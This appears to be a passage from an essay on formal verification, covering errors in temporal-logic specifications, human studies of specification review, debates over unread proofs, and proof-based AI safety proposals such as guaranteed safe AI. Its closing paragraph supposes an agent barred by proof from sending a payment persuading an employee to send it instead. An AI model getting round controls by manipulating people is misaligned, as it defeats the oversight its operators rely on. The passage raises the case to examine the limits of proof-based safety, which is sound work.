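It looks right. In linear temporal logic, a common notation for statements about the order of events, the formula is true if an approval happens at some point and no payment happens before it. The table compares this with what the bank wants, which is a separate approval for every payment:

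| Events | Does this follow the bank's rule? | Is the formula true? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Approve, pay | Yes | Yes |
| Approve, pay, pay | No | Yes |
| Pay, approve | No | No |

The formula is wrong in two of the four cases. It is false on a day when nothing happens, because "until" in this logic requires the approval to come eventually. It also places no limits on what happens after the first approval, so a thousand payments could follow a single approval.

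One can repair it with a weaker word, "unless", which allows the approval never to come, and by starting the rule again after every payment:

```
((not pay) unless approve) and
always (if pay, then from the next step: (not pay) unless approve)
```

This gives the right answer in all four cases. But it forbids two approvals followed by two payments, so it would be wrong for a bank whose manager approves payments in batches. Neither formula requires the approval to be for the same customer or amount as the payment.

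Ben Greenman and colleagues published a study of mistakes like these in 2022, based on three written surveys and a round of interviews over two years. The participants included students and researchers. Some thought that "until" didn't require the second event ever to happen, and some left out "always" because they took it for granted. People made the most mistakes when translating English into formulas, which they have to do when writing a specification. In 2024 Greenman and others reported five more surveys, in which even experts made mistakes.

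A 2023 experiment by Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann is more worrying because it tested whether people could tell a good specification from a bad one. They showed 62 people sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether a robot that followed the rules would always stay safe and win. Some people saw the rules as formulas, some in words and some as a decision tree. On average, their answers were right 45% of the time, no better than guessing between yes and no.

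People tended to accept the rules they were shown, so they did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were also particularly overconfident. In 2024 Isabelle Hurley and colleagues tried to help people by having them work through examples, in some cases with feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither the practice nor the feedback made a significant difference.

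These were short sessions with unfamiliar rules, and experts who spend weeks on one protocol should do much better. A theorem about sorting is also easier to judge than a robot's strategy. Still, people's approval of a specification is weak evidence that it is correct, especially when a model drafted it and they only had to agree. It is safer to test the specification too, as the Signal team did by reintroducing old bugs. Other useful tests are to use a prover to check whether any input satisfies the preconditions, or to try the rules on a few cases with known answers. Running the bank's formula on an empty day would have revealed the first mistake immediately.

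### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain the proof to each other, look for mistakes, simplify it and use it in their own work. The three argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and comes back a few hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They asked why he should feel any better about his program.

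They were right that nobody would read such proofs. Their imaginary proof has about 67 lines for every line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4 and 46 per machine instruction for Signal. But they seem to have been too pessimistic about checking proofs without human readers. A proof checker's kernel is small enough for people to examine closely, and Lean has several independent kernels. They were also too optimistic about the social process. While working on Signal, the Google DeepMind team found 15 gaps and errors in earlier published analysis of part of the protocol, even though experts had presumably read it.

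Their argument works better for specifications. The kernel can't check whether "in order" is defined correctly, so people still have to read the definitions, argue about them and try them out, which is feasible with 26,000 lines.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected in 1988 that a proof can only be about a mathematical object, and that it takes experiments to show whether a physical machine behaves like the model. His article drew angry letters, but his point is hard to deny. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that make most modern processors leak secrets through the timing of work they do in advance and then discard. Proofs based on models that left out timing remained valid, but attackers could get around them. Proofs are still useful, since testing has the same trouble with hardware and covers far fewer inputs. But an auditor should ask how anyone knows that the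 model fits the chip. One way to check is to run the same instructions on both and compare the results.

Thomas Tymoczko, also a philosopher, asked in 1979 what happens to mathematics when nobody can take in a proof and check it from beginning to end. His example was the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases. Tymoczko thought that mathematicians who accepted this proof were relying on something like an experiment. Georges Gonthier removed most of the practical doubt in 2005 with a version that a small kernel could check. But people who want to know why four colours are enough still have little more than a long list of cases.

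Mathematicians now face this much more often. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solved problems are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

A programmer's position is a little different, because she may need only the result. Someone who sends messages with Signal wants them to stay secret and doesn't need to know why they do. But a programmer who has to add a feature needs to know how the program works and why it is designed that way. Checking the proof can show her that her change has broken forward secrecy, but it won't help her think of a better change. Naur would have said that she still lacked the theory of the program.

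### Proof as a route to safe AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for relying on proof because people can't expect to understand everything that a much more capable AI system produces. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people could have the system prove that its code meets their specification, then check the proof with a simple program they trust. A false proof would fail the check even if the system were cleverer than its users or hostile to them. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted hardware that wouldn't run code without such a proof, and hoped that AI could extract what neural networks have learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

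Proof-carrying code is an older idea in which a supplier attaches a proof to a program and the recipient's computer checks it. *Keel* applies this to small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. An earlier attempt, ExoBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large, so even a proof that nobody reads can be too long for a computer to check.

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They proposed that a safe system needs a world model, which describes how its actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

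These correspond closely to the parts of the Signal proof. The model in that proof describes a processor, which engineers designed to follow published rules, but nobody has such rules for how people will react to a chatbot's advice. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that for this reason people shouldn't expect strong proofs about AI's effects on the physical world any time soon.

Writing the specification may be harder still. "No program can read another program's memory" is a statement about a computer, and the seL4 team and others have proved properties much like it. But nobody knows how to write "this advice will do no harm" or "this answer isn't misleading" in a form that a proof checker could check. A system can fully satisfy a precise substitute, such as a list of forbidden words, and still mislead people.

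Supporters can reply that a useful specification doesn't have to capture everything people mean by safety. It can deliberately forbid some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. Supporters can also start with properties that are easy to state, such as that an agent can't reach the internet or make a payment without a person's approval. This seems the most promising part of the programme, and it needs no theory of human values. Tegmark's foundation has begun with something of this kind. His slides show its tools for verifying a cryptographic library in Lean, including a map of which functions call which others and how far each one's verification has progressed.

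Even if a proof shows that an agent can't send a payment, the agent could persuade an employee to send it. The proof about the software would still be correct, because its model didn't include the employee.
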